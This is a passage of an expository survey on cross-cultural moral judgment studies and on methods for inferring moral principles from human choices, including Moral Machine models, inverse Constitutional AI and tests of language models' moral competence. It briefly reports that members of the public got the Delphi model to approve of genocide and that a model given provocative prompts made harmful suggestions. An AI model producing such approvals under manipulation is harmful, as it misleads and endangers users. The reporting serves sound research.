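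Awad's group tried to explain the levels of acceptance by relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can find new friends and partners. Earlier research, mostly in Western countries, had found that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others. That impression should do more harm where friends are hard to replace. Across the 23 countries with data, higher mobility went with more acceptance of all three sacrifices, with correlations of 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the push. The pattern came mainly from a few Asian countries.

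If this explanation is right, some of the variation may be in performance. People in low-mobility societies might think a sacrifice permissible but be reluctant to say so, although Awad and colleagues suggest that social pressure could also make the idea unthinkable. Jiang and Harvey provide some evidence on this. They asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants to estimate how many people out of 100 would find a sacrifice morally acceptable, and then how likely they would be to carry it out themselves. The two groups' estimates of what others would accept did not differ significantly, but the Chinese participants said they were less likely to act. Jiang and Harvey speculate that the Chinese participants cared more about those who would disapprove, but the samples also differed in age, sex and education. The result does suggest that asking people what they would do could reveal a cultural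 difference that asking about acceptability would miss.

### Force and intention in 45 countries

A shared ranking doesn't reveal which features of the cases people respond to. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated Greene's experiments on personal force with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. Participants rated sacrifices in one story about a trolley and another about a speedboat, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

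People in all three clusters rated a sacrifice lower if it required personal force. In the trolley story, the difference was smallest in the Western cluster, so the effect isn't limited to Americans, in whom Greene first found it. The researchers also tested Greene's conclusion that force matters more when the harm is a means than when it is a side effect. They measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, the number of times more probable the results are if the effect exists than if it doesn't, and required a value above 10.

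| Cluster | Effect of force (d) | People in the test of force and means together | Bayes factor | Bayes factor including people who knew such dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.29 | 2,971 | 150 billion | over 10^30 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 690 | 9.4 | 3.1 million |
| Eastern | 0.38 | 323 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

The figures for the Eastern cluster don't show that the combined effect is missing there. The researchers had planned for 1,800 people per cluster, and a Bayes factor of 0.6 is barely evidence in either direction. When they dropped all exclusion rules, they found strong evidence for the effect there too in the trolley story. In the speedboat story, only the Western cluster showed it clearly. More participants in the other two clusters had found the dilemmas confusing, and the speedboat story was originally written for Americans.

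The exclusion rules left 81% of the people tested out of the main analysis, mostly because they already knew about trolley problems. Bago and colleagues had also predicted that force and intention would matter more in collectivist cultures, which emphasise the group over the individual, but their planned tests of this were inconclusive. So the objection to force is about as widespread as the ranking itself. Its connection with harm as a means matters more to a theory of moral grammar, but is well established only in the West.

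### Whose lives a car should spare

Trolley stories involve anonymous strangers, and cultures may differ more over how much it matters who the victims are. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected nearly 40 million decisions about such cases from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to their website saw pictures of two possible outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, and clicked on the one they preferred. Each session contained 13 such choices.

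The choices varied nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low social status, pedestrians or passengers, people crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car swerved or stayed on course. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for humans, for more lives and for the young. Young characters were spared about three times in four, 49 percentage points more often than old characters.

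To look for cultural patterns, the researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and grouped those with similar scores on the nine factors. They found three clusters:

| Cluster | Examples | Distinctive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan | weaker preference for the young and for high status |
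| Southern | Latin America, France and its territories | stronger preference for the young, high status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

The same clusters appeared among people who looked only at the pictures, so differences in translation don't explain them. But a method like this will divide almost any set of countries into groups. The researchers also rescaled each factor by how much countries differed on it, so a modest difference on a factor where countries nearly agree could count as much as a large difference on another factor. The three clusters are a convenient summary, but they shouldn't be treated as three moral grammars.

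The correlations with social conditions are more informative. Participants from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly, and those from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people crossing illegally. The preference for saving more lives was stronger in individualistic cultures, and the preference for the young was weaker in collectivist ones, where people emphasise respect for the old. People in nearly all countries preferred to spare women, and this preference was stronger where women's health and survival were better. These correlations between countries may have other causes, but they seem to fit the idea that people absorb their society's norms much better than the idea that culture sets a few switches in a shared moral grammar.

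The sample was self-selected and, like the one for the trolley cases, probably overrepresents people interested in technology. The task is also an odd way to study permissibility. Someone who thinks that status should make no difference had no way to say so, and everyone who preferred one outcome may have considered both permissible. Researchers have since fitted statistical models to these choices and given language models similar choices in many languages.

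### Small-scale societies

All these surveys required internet access. Anthropologists have tested some of the same ideas in small-scale societies, where most people know one another and many grow or hunt their own food.

Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, worked in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua. Since no one there lives near a railway, they added stories about stampeding cattle. In one, a man can close a gate to send the herd towards one person instead of five. In the other, he can push someone off a fence into the animals' path. In the first study, 94% of participants said they would throw the railway switch and 78% said they would push the man off the footbridge. In the cattle stories, 94% said they would close the gate and 62% said they would push. In almost every comparison, these figures are higher than those for any of Awad's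 42 countries.

In a second study, 120 villagers rated the acts from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The switch averaged 3.70 and the push 3.64, so the usual difference almost disappeared. The difference for the cattle, 3.68 against 3.44, wasn't significant either. The study could reliably detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. Answers were also unstable. Among 47 people who took part in both rounds of the first study, refusals rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. Still, the villagers' comments fit their high ratings. Many said that one death was better than five, and some mentioned consequences that Western participants seldom consider. One said that burying five men would be a lot of work.

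Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues found that the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, by contrast, rarely chose to sacrifice one man for five, less often than any other group tested by then. The researchers thought this was largely because a victim's relatives might take revenge. If so, the Yali were judging a different case, in which throwing the switch could start a feud. Two societies could share every moral rule and still reach different verdicts because they expect different consequences. Before attributing a difference in verdicts to a parameter, a researcher therefore has to check that both groups give the act the same structural description.

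Cultures also differ in whether they judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions. In a 2010 study, Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser tested a rural Maya community in Mexico. In one pair of stories, a truck is heading for five people, and a bystander either calls a man into its path or keeps silent while he walks into it. Western participants usually judge the action more harshly, but the Maya judged the two equally bad. They did condemn harm more when it involved contact and used the victim as a means than when it did neither. Winking and Koster, who followed this study closely, found that the Nicaraguan villagers also made no distinction between calling and keeping silent, though the villagers thought both were fairly good.

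In Cushman's study, people could state the action principle more often than the others. Perhaps it is easy to state because Western children hear it discussed, which could explain its absence elsewhere. Abarbanell and Hauser suggested another explanation, that people in close-knit communities imagine the characters as acquaintances, whom everyone has a duty to help. Earlier experiments had found that Americans, too, distinguish less between action and omission when the people in a story are friends.

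### Do people everywhere care about intentions?

In trolley stories the agent always knows that someone will die, so these studies don't test how people judge accidents. *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared judgments of deliberate and accidental wrongs in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. The stories involved theft, physical harm, poisoning and the breaking of food taboos. People in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave intentions a lot of weight, but some groups gave them less, and in some cases intentions made no difference. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the Western pattern may reflect norms that developed fairly recently.

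Societies where people ignore intentions when judging an act, if they exist, could be a more serious problem for a universal moral grammar than anything in the trolley surveys. Mikhail's rules against battery and homicide apply only to what people do purposely or knowingly, and double effect depends on what they intend, so those rules would not be universal.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the study shows this. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (Sperber, 2016), he examines the most striking case, the Yasawa islanders of Fiji, who rated accidents and deliberate wrongs alike. But they gave nearly everything the same mild rating, near the middle of the scale, and may have thought this was the proper way to answer. The theft story was also about strangers, and nearly all Yasawans know one another. Barrett replied in the comments that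 some or all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, and that comparing many societies trades off against understanding each one in depth. That is a reasonable defence of collecting the data, but the conclusion about moral judgment is still much less secure than the study's title suggests.

A closer study of one place suggests how intentions can seem not to matter. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet these people understand the difference between doing wrong on purpose and by accident, even in cases of incest. Astuti and Bloch argue that people consider who is to blame separately from what such an act does to society. Someone who asked only how bad the act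 was could easily mistake an answer about the damage for an answer about blame.

Western participants also condemn unknowing incest, and *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) notes that people everywhere judge by visible actions and outcomes in some contexts. So societies may differ in how many kinds of wrong they judge this way. A defender of parameters could call this a setting, but the setting would have to differ between theft, poisoning and incest.

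### A shared grammar, shared problems or learned norms

If everyone had the same moral grammar, one would expect a uniform ranking. Awad and colleagues therefore attribute the ranking to basic cognitive processes, although Jiang and Harvey point out that they offer no separate evidence for this. Jiang and Harvey's own study provides a little support for Mikhail's version of the grammar. Neither the English nor the Chinese participants' answers differed significantly depending on whether the people in the story would die or would fully recover from their injuries. A rule against battery predicts this, since killing and injuring are both batteries. But the severity changed for the one and the five together, so someone who was just comparing the number of people harmed could have given the same answers.

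Societies could also agree because they face the same problems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in 1995 that hunters everywhere throw spears point first, which can be explained without an innate rule about spears. Every society has to restrain violence among its members, and every child learns that pushing hurts. On Cushman's account of learned aversions, that would be enough to make people everywhere judge the push worse than the switch. Bago's group predicted that force would affect judgments in every culture, partly because all cultures regulate violence.

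*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* fits this explanation too. In five small-scale societies and two large ones, people condemned wrongs less if they happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of them. That makes sense if the purpose of condemning people is to manage relations with neighbours. The effect of authorities' approval also conflicts with Dwyer's starting point, that even small children regard moral wrongs as wrong whatever the authorities say. The researchers note, however, that several evolutionary accounts would predict these results, and an innate moral faculty could have evolved for the same purpose.

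Learned norms explain the variation best. They can account for the connections with inequality and law, the rise in acceptance over a few decades, and the lack of a distinction between actions and omissions in two villages. They explain the shared ranking less well, unless the norms themselves are similar everywhere, which shared problems could explain. On present evidence, shared problems and local learning together can explain nearly everything in these surveys. An innate grammar can also explain the ranking, but it explains little that the other two can't. Studies of young children in several societies would be a better test, because an innate core should make the children's judgments more alike across societies than their parents' are.

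### Whether parameters can fit any finding

Critics complain that a theory with parameters can fit any set of moral judgments. If one society accepts honour killing and another condemns it, supporters can say that the parameter is on in the first and off in the second. If researchers study ten kinds of act and allow one on/off parameter for each, the theory permits all 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts. Bucciarelli and colleagues make a related criticism, that the theory is hard to test because its supporters have proposed so few actual rules.

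The reply is that parameters are supposed to restrict the possibilities. Hauser says that they make a child's task easier because they rule out most conceivable languages. With three settings for the ten acts, the theory would permit at most 2^3 = 8 patterns, less than 1% of the total, and a single society with a ninth pattern would refute it. Rizzi's proposal about Italian could be refuted in the same way, so Gilligan was able to find that part of it was wrong.

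This is a good defence of parameters in general, but Hauser's examples can't be tested in the same way, because he doesn't say how many settings there are or which judgments should change together. Nobody predicted the Southern cluster's combination of stronger preferences for the young, women, the fit and people of high status, though it might look like the effect of one setting.

The results on omissions suggest a better test. If one parameter determines whether letting harm happen counts as causing it, people in a community like the Maya village should also make no distinction between poisoning someone and withholding the antidote, or between breaking a neighbour's fence and watching it fall. Even if they made none, ordinary learning could explain the same pattern, because Ayars and Nichols found that people who learn several rules against allowing an outcome expect the next rule to be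 of the same kind. But learning of that kind should come in degrees and continue in adulthood. If adults who move to such a village gradually come to judge omissions as their new neighbours do, that would count against a parameter set in childhood.

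## Programs that extract principles from judgments

Philosophers and psychologists came up with almost all the principles in this debate themselves, usually after studying a few dozen cases. A program can search far more cases, and a machine that has to infer people's values will need a method like this. Some researchers have written programs that give each feature of a case, such as the victim's age, a weight and adjust the weights until they predict people's choices. Others have used a language model to write principles in plain English, then checked how many choices the principles predict.

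### Weights on features

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted numbers to choices from the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars with failed brakes. They describe each outcome by who survives it. A conversion table translates the website's twenty kinds of character into more general features, so that a girl, for example, counts as both female and young. Each feature has a weight, which represents how much a person values saving someone who has it. The utility of an outcome is the weighted sum

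u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ,

where x₁ is the number of survivors with the first feature and w₁ is its weight. The difference between the two utilities then gives the probability that the person will choose to swerve:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_swerve − u_stay))).

Suppose that a car is about to hit a girl who is crossing illegally, and that it can swerve and hit two old men instead. With made-up weights of 1 for being human, 0.9 for being young, −0.5 for being old and −0.3 for crossing illegally, the utilities are:

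| Choice | Survivors | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | the girl | 1 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.6 |
| Stay | two old men | 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.0 |

The difference is 0.6, so this person has a 65% chance of swerving. Someone who cares more about the law, with a weight of −1.3 for crossing illegally, gives the girl's survival a utility of only 0.6 and has a 40% chance of swerving.

The model has 18 features, but a session on the website has only 13 choices, too few to determine one person's weights. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that each person's weights come from a bell curve around the average of a group, such as a country, and they estimate the group and its members together. Imagine that a group's weights for youth average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that one member's eight choices, taken alone, suggest a weight of 0.1 with an uncertainty of 1. If each figure counts in proportion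 to 1 divided by its squared uncertainty, the best estimate for this member is

(0.1/1² + 0.9/0.5²) ÷ (1/1² + 1/0.5²) = 3.7 ÷ 5 = 0.74.

After eight choices, the estimate mostly reflects what other people in the group value. After eighty, the uncertainty would be about 0.32 and the estimate would fall to 0.33. The method needs few answers from each person, but it makes unusual people look more typical than they are.

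To test the model, Kim and colleagues fitted it to each person's first eight choices and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as the group grew from 4 to 128 people, and were better than those of a version with one set of weights for everybody. A version that fitted each person's weights separately didn't improve as the group grew, because it couldn't use one person's answers to learn about another. They reported the accuracies only in a graph.

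The researchers also looked at how long 1,727 Americans took to answer. People were slower on the dilemmas for which the model gave a probability close to 50%. This is good evidence for the model, since it was not fitted to response times. The researchers suggest that response times could also help to identify mistakes, because a wrong answer is more likely to be a mistake if it follows a long pause. But in their model, a long pause means that the two outcomes have nearly equal utility, so neither answer is much of a mistake.

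### Learning how much other people count

The model extends a theory that Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017). They ask how a child could learn, from a few people's decisions, to weigh the interests of people she has never met. They explicitly compare this to learning a language, and think the solution may resemble setting parameters or ranking grammatical constraints, which some linguists have proposed as an alternative to parameters.

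Their principles are six relationships: being oneself, being family, belonging to the same group, having exchanged favours, belonging to the same cooperative community, and being a person. How much someone counts is the sum of the weights of all the relationships that apply, plus any personal attachment. For example, a woman might give a weight of 0.3 to herself, 0.25 to family, 0.2 to her group, 0.1 to people she has exchanged favours with, 0.05 to the cooperative community and 0.1 to everyone. A cousin in her group then counts for 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55, and a stranger from outside it for 0.1. If everyone would benefit equally, she would rather help the cousin than five strangers, but would rather help six strangers than the cousin. Martin complained that Mikhail's model leaves out partiality towards relatives and one's own group. This model can represent that partiality with six numbers,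 however many people are involved.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner mostly observed relatives and members of its own group, so it quickly inferred their weights but remained uncertain about the other group's. This shows that such a learner could succeed, but it is not evidence that children learn this way, because the study has no data from children or adults.

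After inferring other people's weights, the learner still has to set her own. In the simulations, she moves her weights towards those of the people she values, starting with a parent. She also adjusts them to fit her feelings. If she grows fond of someone outside both her group and the cooperative community, she raises the weight of the principle about everyone, because no other principle covers this person. She then values all other strangers more too. Hating such a person has the opposite effect. Moving towards the weights of valued people has a parallel in language, since children also pick up the dialect of people they like. Adjusting weights to fit feelings has no obvious parallel there, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare it to Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

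### Using a neural network to find missing principles

In both models, the researchers chose the features, so the program couldn't assign a weight to a feature they hadn't thought of. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) introduced a way to find missing features, using more than 15 million Moral Machine choices between two sets of pedestrians. Its starting model had 22 weights: one for each kind of character, one for the side the car was on, and one for whether people were crossing legally.

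The usual way to improve such a model is to look at the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. But the average squared gap between model and data has two parts,

E[(data − model)²] = E[(truth − model)²] + σ²,

where σ² is the noise in the data, and the largest gaps may be mostly noise. In the worst case for the starting model, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26% chose to kill the humans. A gap that large can't be bad luck in sampling, so something probably went wrong with the data for that dilemma. No moral principle could explain it, and looking for one would waste the researchers' time.

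Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the same choices. It had over three thousand adjustable numbers and could combine features in any way. With enough data, such a network estimates the true pattern better than the raw percentages do, so a gap between its predictions and the simple model's probably reflects a real feature the simple model lacks. The "regret" in the title is this error, which the simple model could have avoided.

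*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a preliminary paper by the same researchers, gives an example. A car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve and hit a cat that is crossing legally. Respondents chose to save the woman in 78% of answers. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted 41%, because its penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. The researchers inferred that people give humans priority over animals almost regardless of these details, and added a feature for choices between humans and animals to the simple model. They then repeated the process several times.

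| Model | Correct predictions for new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Only swerving and legality | 63.0% |
| Only the characters | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting model) | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts, such as humans against animals and old against young | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts and combinations of features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Different people answer the same dilemma differently, so a program that always gave the majority's answer would be right only about 80.4% of the time. The simple model gets most of the way to that limit and does as well as the network, but the added features improved its accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. The Moral Machine's designers had also used the same six contrasts to generate the dilemmas, so the method partly recovered the experiment's design. Participants did respond to these contrasts, though, without anyone pointing them out.

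Because a search through so much data can turn up accidental patterns, Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings in new experiments, with predictions registered in advance. One finding was that people favor humans over animals less strongly when the human is a criminal. Depending on the details, 63 to 78% of participants saved a criminal rather than a dog, compared with 79 to 91% for other people. The experiments also supported a finding about pedestrians who might or might not have been crossing legally. People gave the benefit of the doubt to women and athletes much more often than to men and large people.

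The remaining finding was that people are less likely to save a group that crosses illegally if it includes an adult as well as a child. Three of the four expected differences were significant. But the published table shows more people saving the group with the adult, the reverse of what the text and the original data show. Either the table's columns are swapped or the finding failed to replicate.

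### What a weighted sum leaves out

The 211 weights in Agrawal and colleagues' final model are hard to read as principles, though the researchers call the model entirely interpretable. A dog's weight is 0.33 and a man's is 0.34, but a separate feature for humans against animals, with a weight of 1.03, favours the man whenever the choice is between them. In another model the researchers fitted to the same data, the dog's weight is 0.15 and the man's is 0.69. Some features also duplicate combinations of others, so many different sets of weights would give exactly the same predictions. One can therefore learn little about what people value from a single weight without considering the rest.

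A more basic problem is that a sum ignores how the parts of an act fit together. Ned's and Oscar's stories both contain a switch, a heavy object or body that slows the train, one death and five rescues. If the features only count who lives, who dies and what the agent does, the two acts have the same utility. Similarly, word counts can't distinguish "John kisses Mary" from "Mary kisses John".

Researchers could add a feature for harm as a means, but someone would have to decide which cases involve it. Mikhail's conversion rules were meant to do this, but he left them unfinished. The Moral Machine's data wouldn't help, because the car in its scenarios never uses one person's body to save another.

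Linguists have also proposed grammars with weighted constraints, so the weights themselves aren't the obstacle, but those constraints apply to the structure of a sentence. In morality, weights may even be an improvement on strict rules. Suppose that each life counts for 0.75 and that using someone as a means subtracts 6. Frank's push to save five people saves a net four lives, so its value is 4 × 0.75 − 6 = −3, and about 5% of people would accept it. If it saved nine people, the value would be 0 and half would accept it. Mikhail's rules forbid the push however many people it saves, but most people would probably make an exception if the number were large enough.

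### Principles in words

A written principle can mention things that no one has listed as features, such as whether an answer is condescending. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a language model with a list of such principles, called a constitution. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that people write the list, and a copy of the model criticises each draft answer against one randomly chosen principle.

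*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process. It starts with pairs of chatbot answers from which people have picked the better one, and looks for the short list of principles that best enables a language model to reproduce those choices. Most of the choices concern the quality of an answer, and few concern right and wrong, but the task is still to infer principles from judgments, as it is for the moral grammarian.

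The method has five steps. First, a language model proposes several principles that might explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". A second program then groups principles with similar meanings, and the third step keeps one from each group at random. In the fourth step, a language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, recording whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant. Finally, the method drops principles that are wrong more often than right or that apply to less than a tenth of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes, and the top few become the constitution.

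Findeis and colleagues first tried extracting principles from artificial choices whose principles they knew, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The resulting lists of principles, called constitutions, often came close to the real ones. Human choices are harder to use as a test because a language model may already share people's preferences. On one set of human choices, the model predicted the choices about as well without a constitution as with one, so its success was not evidence that the principles were right.

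The researchers therefore reversed every choice in that set, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. Without a constitution, the language model GPT-4o's answers matched 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed choices, they matched 66% of unseen ones. The method can evidently extract information the model would not have supplied on its own. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the result also depends on which model is given the principles.

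The method can also find patterns that people are unlikely to give as reasons. In two large collections, the principle of selecting the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of people's choices. The annotators may have unconsciously preferred length, or they may have wanted more information, which longer answers tend to contain. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show which principles people used and that several constitutions may fit equally well. In Chomsky's terms, their test measures observational adequacy.

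### Why a list of principles isn't yet a decision rule

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their first novel is any good, and a constitution favours answers that are honest, kind and short. One answer is more honest, while the other is kinder and shorter. If the principles count equally, the second answer is better, but if honesty takes priority, the first is. The constitution doesn't settle which method to use, whereas Mikhail's rules specify which rule gives way to which.

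Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters. They used six language models to extract constitutions from three collections of human choices, and applied each constitution in several ways. They also tested a refined procedure that discards weak principles early and uses a language model to rewrite middling ones based on where they succeed and fail. The table gives the share of new choices that each method reproduced; guessing would reproduce 50%.

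| How the principles are applied | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree learned from the votes | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The language model and the majority vote agreed on only 73% of choices with the original principles and 78% with the refined ones. Their agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because the figures for the original principles imply that when the two methods agreed, they matched the human choice about 67% of the time, hardly more often than the language model did overall.

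The refinement helped the majority vote more than it helped the language model. Clifford and colleagues think this is because a language model can use its own preferences to make up for vague or missing principles, whereas a vote can use only the principles. If so, some of the 64.5% is due to the model's own preferences, and the constitution explains people's choices less well than its score suggests.

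Language models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time for the original principles and 73% for the refined ones. Much of this disagreement comes from each model's own inconsistency, since a single model that applied the original principles twice gave the same result only 81% of the time. Switching models adds about eight percentage points of disagreement.

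The 65% result is harder to evaluate because there is no estimate of the best possible score. Agrawal and colleagues could estimate theirs because many people had judged the same dilemmas. Some of the remaining 35% may be impossible to predict, since one of the three collections is PRISM, in which Ghafouri's group found that people often contradicted their own ratings.

A decision tree is a set of nested rules in which each answer determines the next question, much as a prohibition in a moral grammar leads to its exceptions. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce exactly a majority vote of d principles, where d is odd. For 29 principles, that is 2^14 = 16,384 end points. A tree that applies 29 principles in a fixed order of priority needs only 59.

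If people reach verdicts by adding up many small considerations, a short set of rules with exceptions can't reproduce those verdicts exactly. A weighted sum is more flexible because it can also reproduce a strict priority order, if each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined. The refined majority vote did slightly better than the trees, which fits the idea that people add up considerations, but the difference is too small to establish it.

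### Learning from the reasons people give

A person's choice between two answers doesn't show why they made it. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other is longer, offers help and asks what the two words mean. An annotator preferred the longer reply and wrote that the shorter one was "a little snarky" and seemed dismissive. A program given only the choice might instead infer a preference for detail.

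Bell and colleagues therefore have a language model turn people's written reasons into general principles. Their program groups and summarises the principles, then keeps those that best predict the choices. Half of their final constitution comes from these reasons, and the other half from a separate survey in which people described the principles they thought AI should follow.

They included the survey because people's choices can reveal only the principles that the cases test. Chatbots seldom give dangerous advice in ordinary conversations, so the choices provide little evidence that people object to it. The constitution they derived from choices alone has ten principles, which cover matters such as clarity, detail and politeness but not harm. They then trained a small language model on each constitution and gave both models prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model trained on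 the choices-only constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its answers, compared with 11% for the other model. Similarly, a linguist who collected only everyday sentences would learn little about the rules for rare constructions.

In a survey of 51 people, 41 personally preferred the constitution based on reasons and general values. Those who explained their preference often mentioned accuracy, safety and fairness. This preference doesn't show that the reasons helped, because the general values may have produced it. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and saw little difference between the two constitutions. The clearest difference, on fairness, favoured the constitution based on choices alone. People's liking for a constitution is also poor evidence that it describes how they judge, since they would probably have liked "Killing is wrong" too.

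Asking for reasons also brings back the problem that made researchers turn to judgments, since a written reason is only an expressed principle. The annotator may have disliked the shorter reply for its length and only thought of the tone afterwards. Bell and colleagues accept that their method can't establish which principles people used, but believe reasons bring it closer to doing so. This may be true of only some principles. Going by Cushman's experiments, a program that relied on reasons would probably find the principle about actions and omissions but miss the one about means and side effects.

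Checking whether principles predict people's choices rules out some bad principles, but only if rival principles predict different choices in the cases used. In the "flurk" example, the friendlier reply is also the longer one, so friendliness and length predict the same choice. The principles from the general survey can't be checked even this way, because there are no choices to compare them with.

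Reasons are more useful as guesses to test. If the annotator mentions tone, a researcher can write a short friendly reply and a long dismissive one, and ask her to choose again. If she consistently picks the friendly reply in pairs like this, tone probably did matter to her. If she keeps picking the longer one, tone probably didn't produce her original choice.

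## Language models that reproduce judgments without stated rules

A large language model can also judge a moral case without anyone giving it weights or written principles for the task. It learns grammar in a similar way. Developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, without teaching it grammatical rules. Linguists can then give it two sentences that differ in one respect and check which one it treats as more probable. In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues did this with 67,000 pairs of English sentences. GPT-2, a tiny model by present standards, favoured the grammatical sentence in about 82% of the pairs, compared with 89% for people. If models can learn grammar from text, perhaps they can learn a moral grammar from it too.

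The comparison is weak in one respect, because people rarely write down the rule behind "where the party's tonight" but often write down moral rules, along with arguments, verdicts and entire books about trolley problems. A model may judge Frank's push as people do because its training text included the usual answer. That text also contains far more words than any child hears. The model's success would show that people's writing contains enough information to reproduce their judgments, which matters for value learning, but not that a child could learn the same distinctions from what parents say.

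### Delphi

In October 2021 Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained further on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. They took the idea of starting from judgments instead of principles partly from Rawls's 1951 article. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child wrong. Human checkers accepted about 92% of its answers, compared with 52% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time. But members of the public soon got Delphi to approve of genocide if it made everybody happy. It had probably learned from its examples that making people happy counts in favour of an act, but not that this has limits.

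Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that systems like Delphi can predict common moral opinions without being able to reason morally. They compare this to a program that predicts how people answer arithmetic questions, including their usual mistakes, but doesn't understand arithmetic. The comparison fits a machine meant to give good advice better than it fits moral grammar, because a researcher describing how people judge has no independent standard of correctness to check their judgments against. Even so, a high rate of agreement with people's judgments doesn't make a model descriptively adequate.

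### A facsimile of competence

Later models did well without Delphi's special training. In one experiment, people rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly higher than that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that such results don't establish moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of coauthor Joshua May's university, performance means giving morally appropriate answers, while competence means basing those answers on morally relevant considerations.

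Linguists mostly apply this distinction to speakers who know more than their answers show. Haas and colleagues are concerned with the reverse, where a model's answers suggest more knowledge than it has. They call this the facsimile problem, because the model may only be reproducing patterns from its training text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. Most researchers test for a much less demanding kind of competence.

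Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on cases they can't have seen before, and changing both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if it protects a surprise party, whatever the day of the week. A competent judge's verdict should change when the party is added, but not when only the day changes. Linguists use pairs of sentences in the same way. The format of the question shouldn't matter either, but some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

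### Small rewordings that change the meaning

Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the models did well because the wording was familiar. They altered the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by changing a few words in each, sometimes only one letter. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

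Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Their average rating for the beard scenario rose from −2.9 to 0.5 after the rewording, while GPT-4o mini's hardly changed, from −3.9 to −3.8. When a campaign to free "wrongfully convicted" prisoners became one to free "rightfully convicted" prisoners, people's average fell from 2.6 to −1.4, while the model's went from 3.9 to 3.8. Across all 30 scenarios, people's averages changed by 2.2 points. The last column of the table gives the correlation each model would have had with people's ratings of the reworded scenarios if it had just repeated its original ratings.

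| Model | Average change in rating | Match with people, original | Match with people, reworded | Match if it had ignored the rewording |
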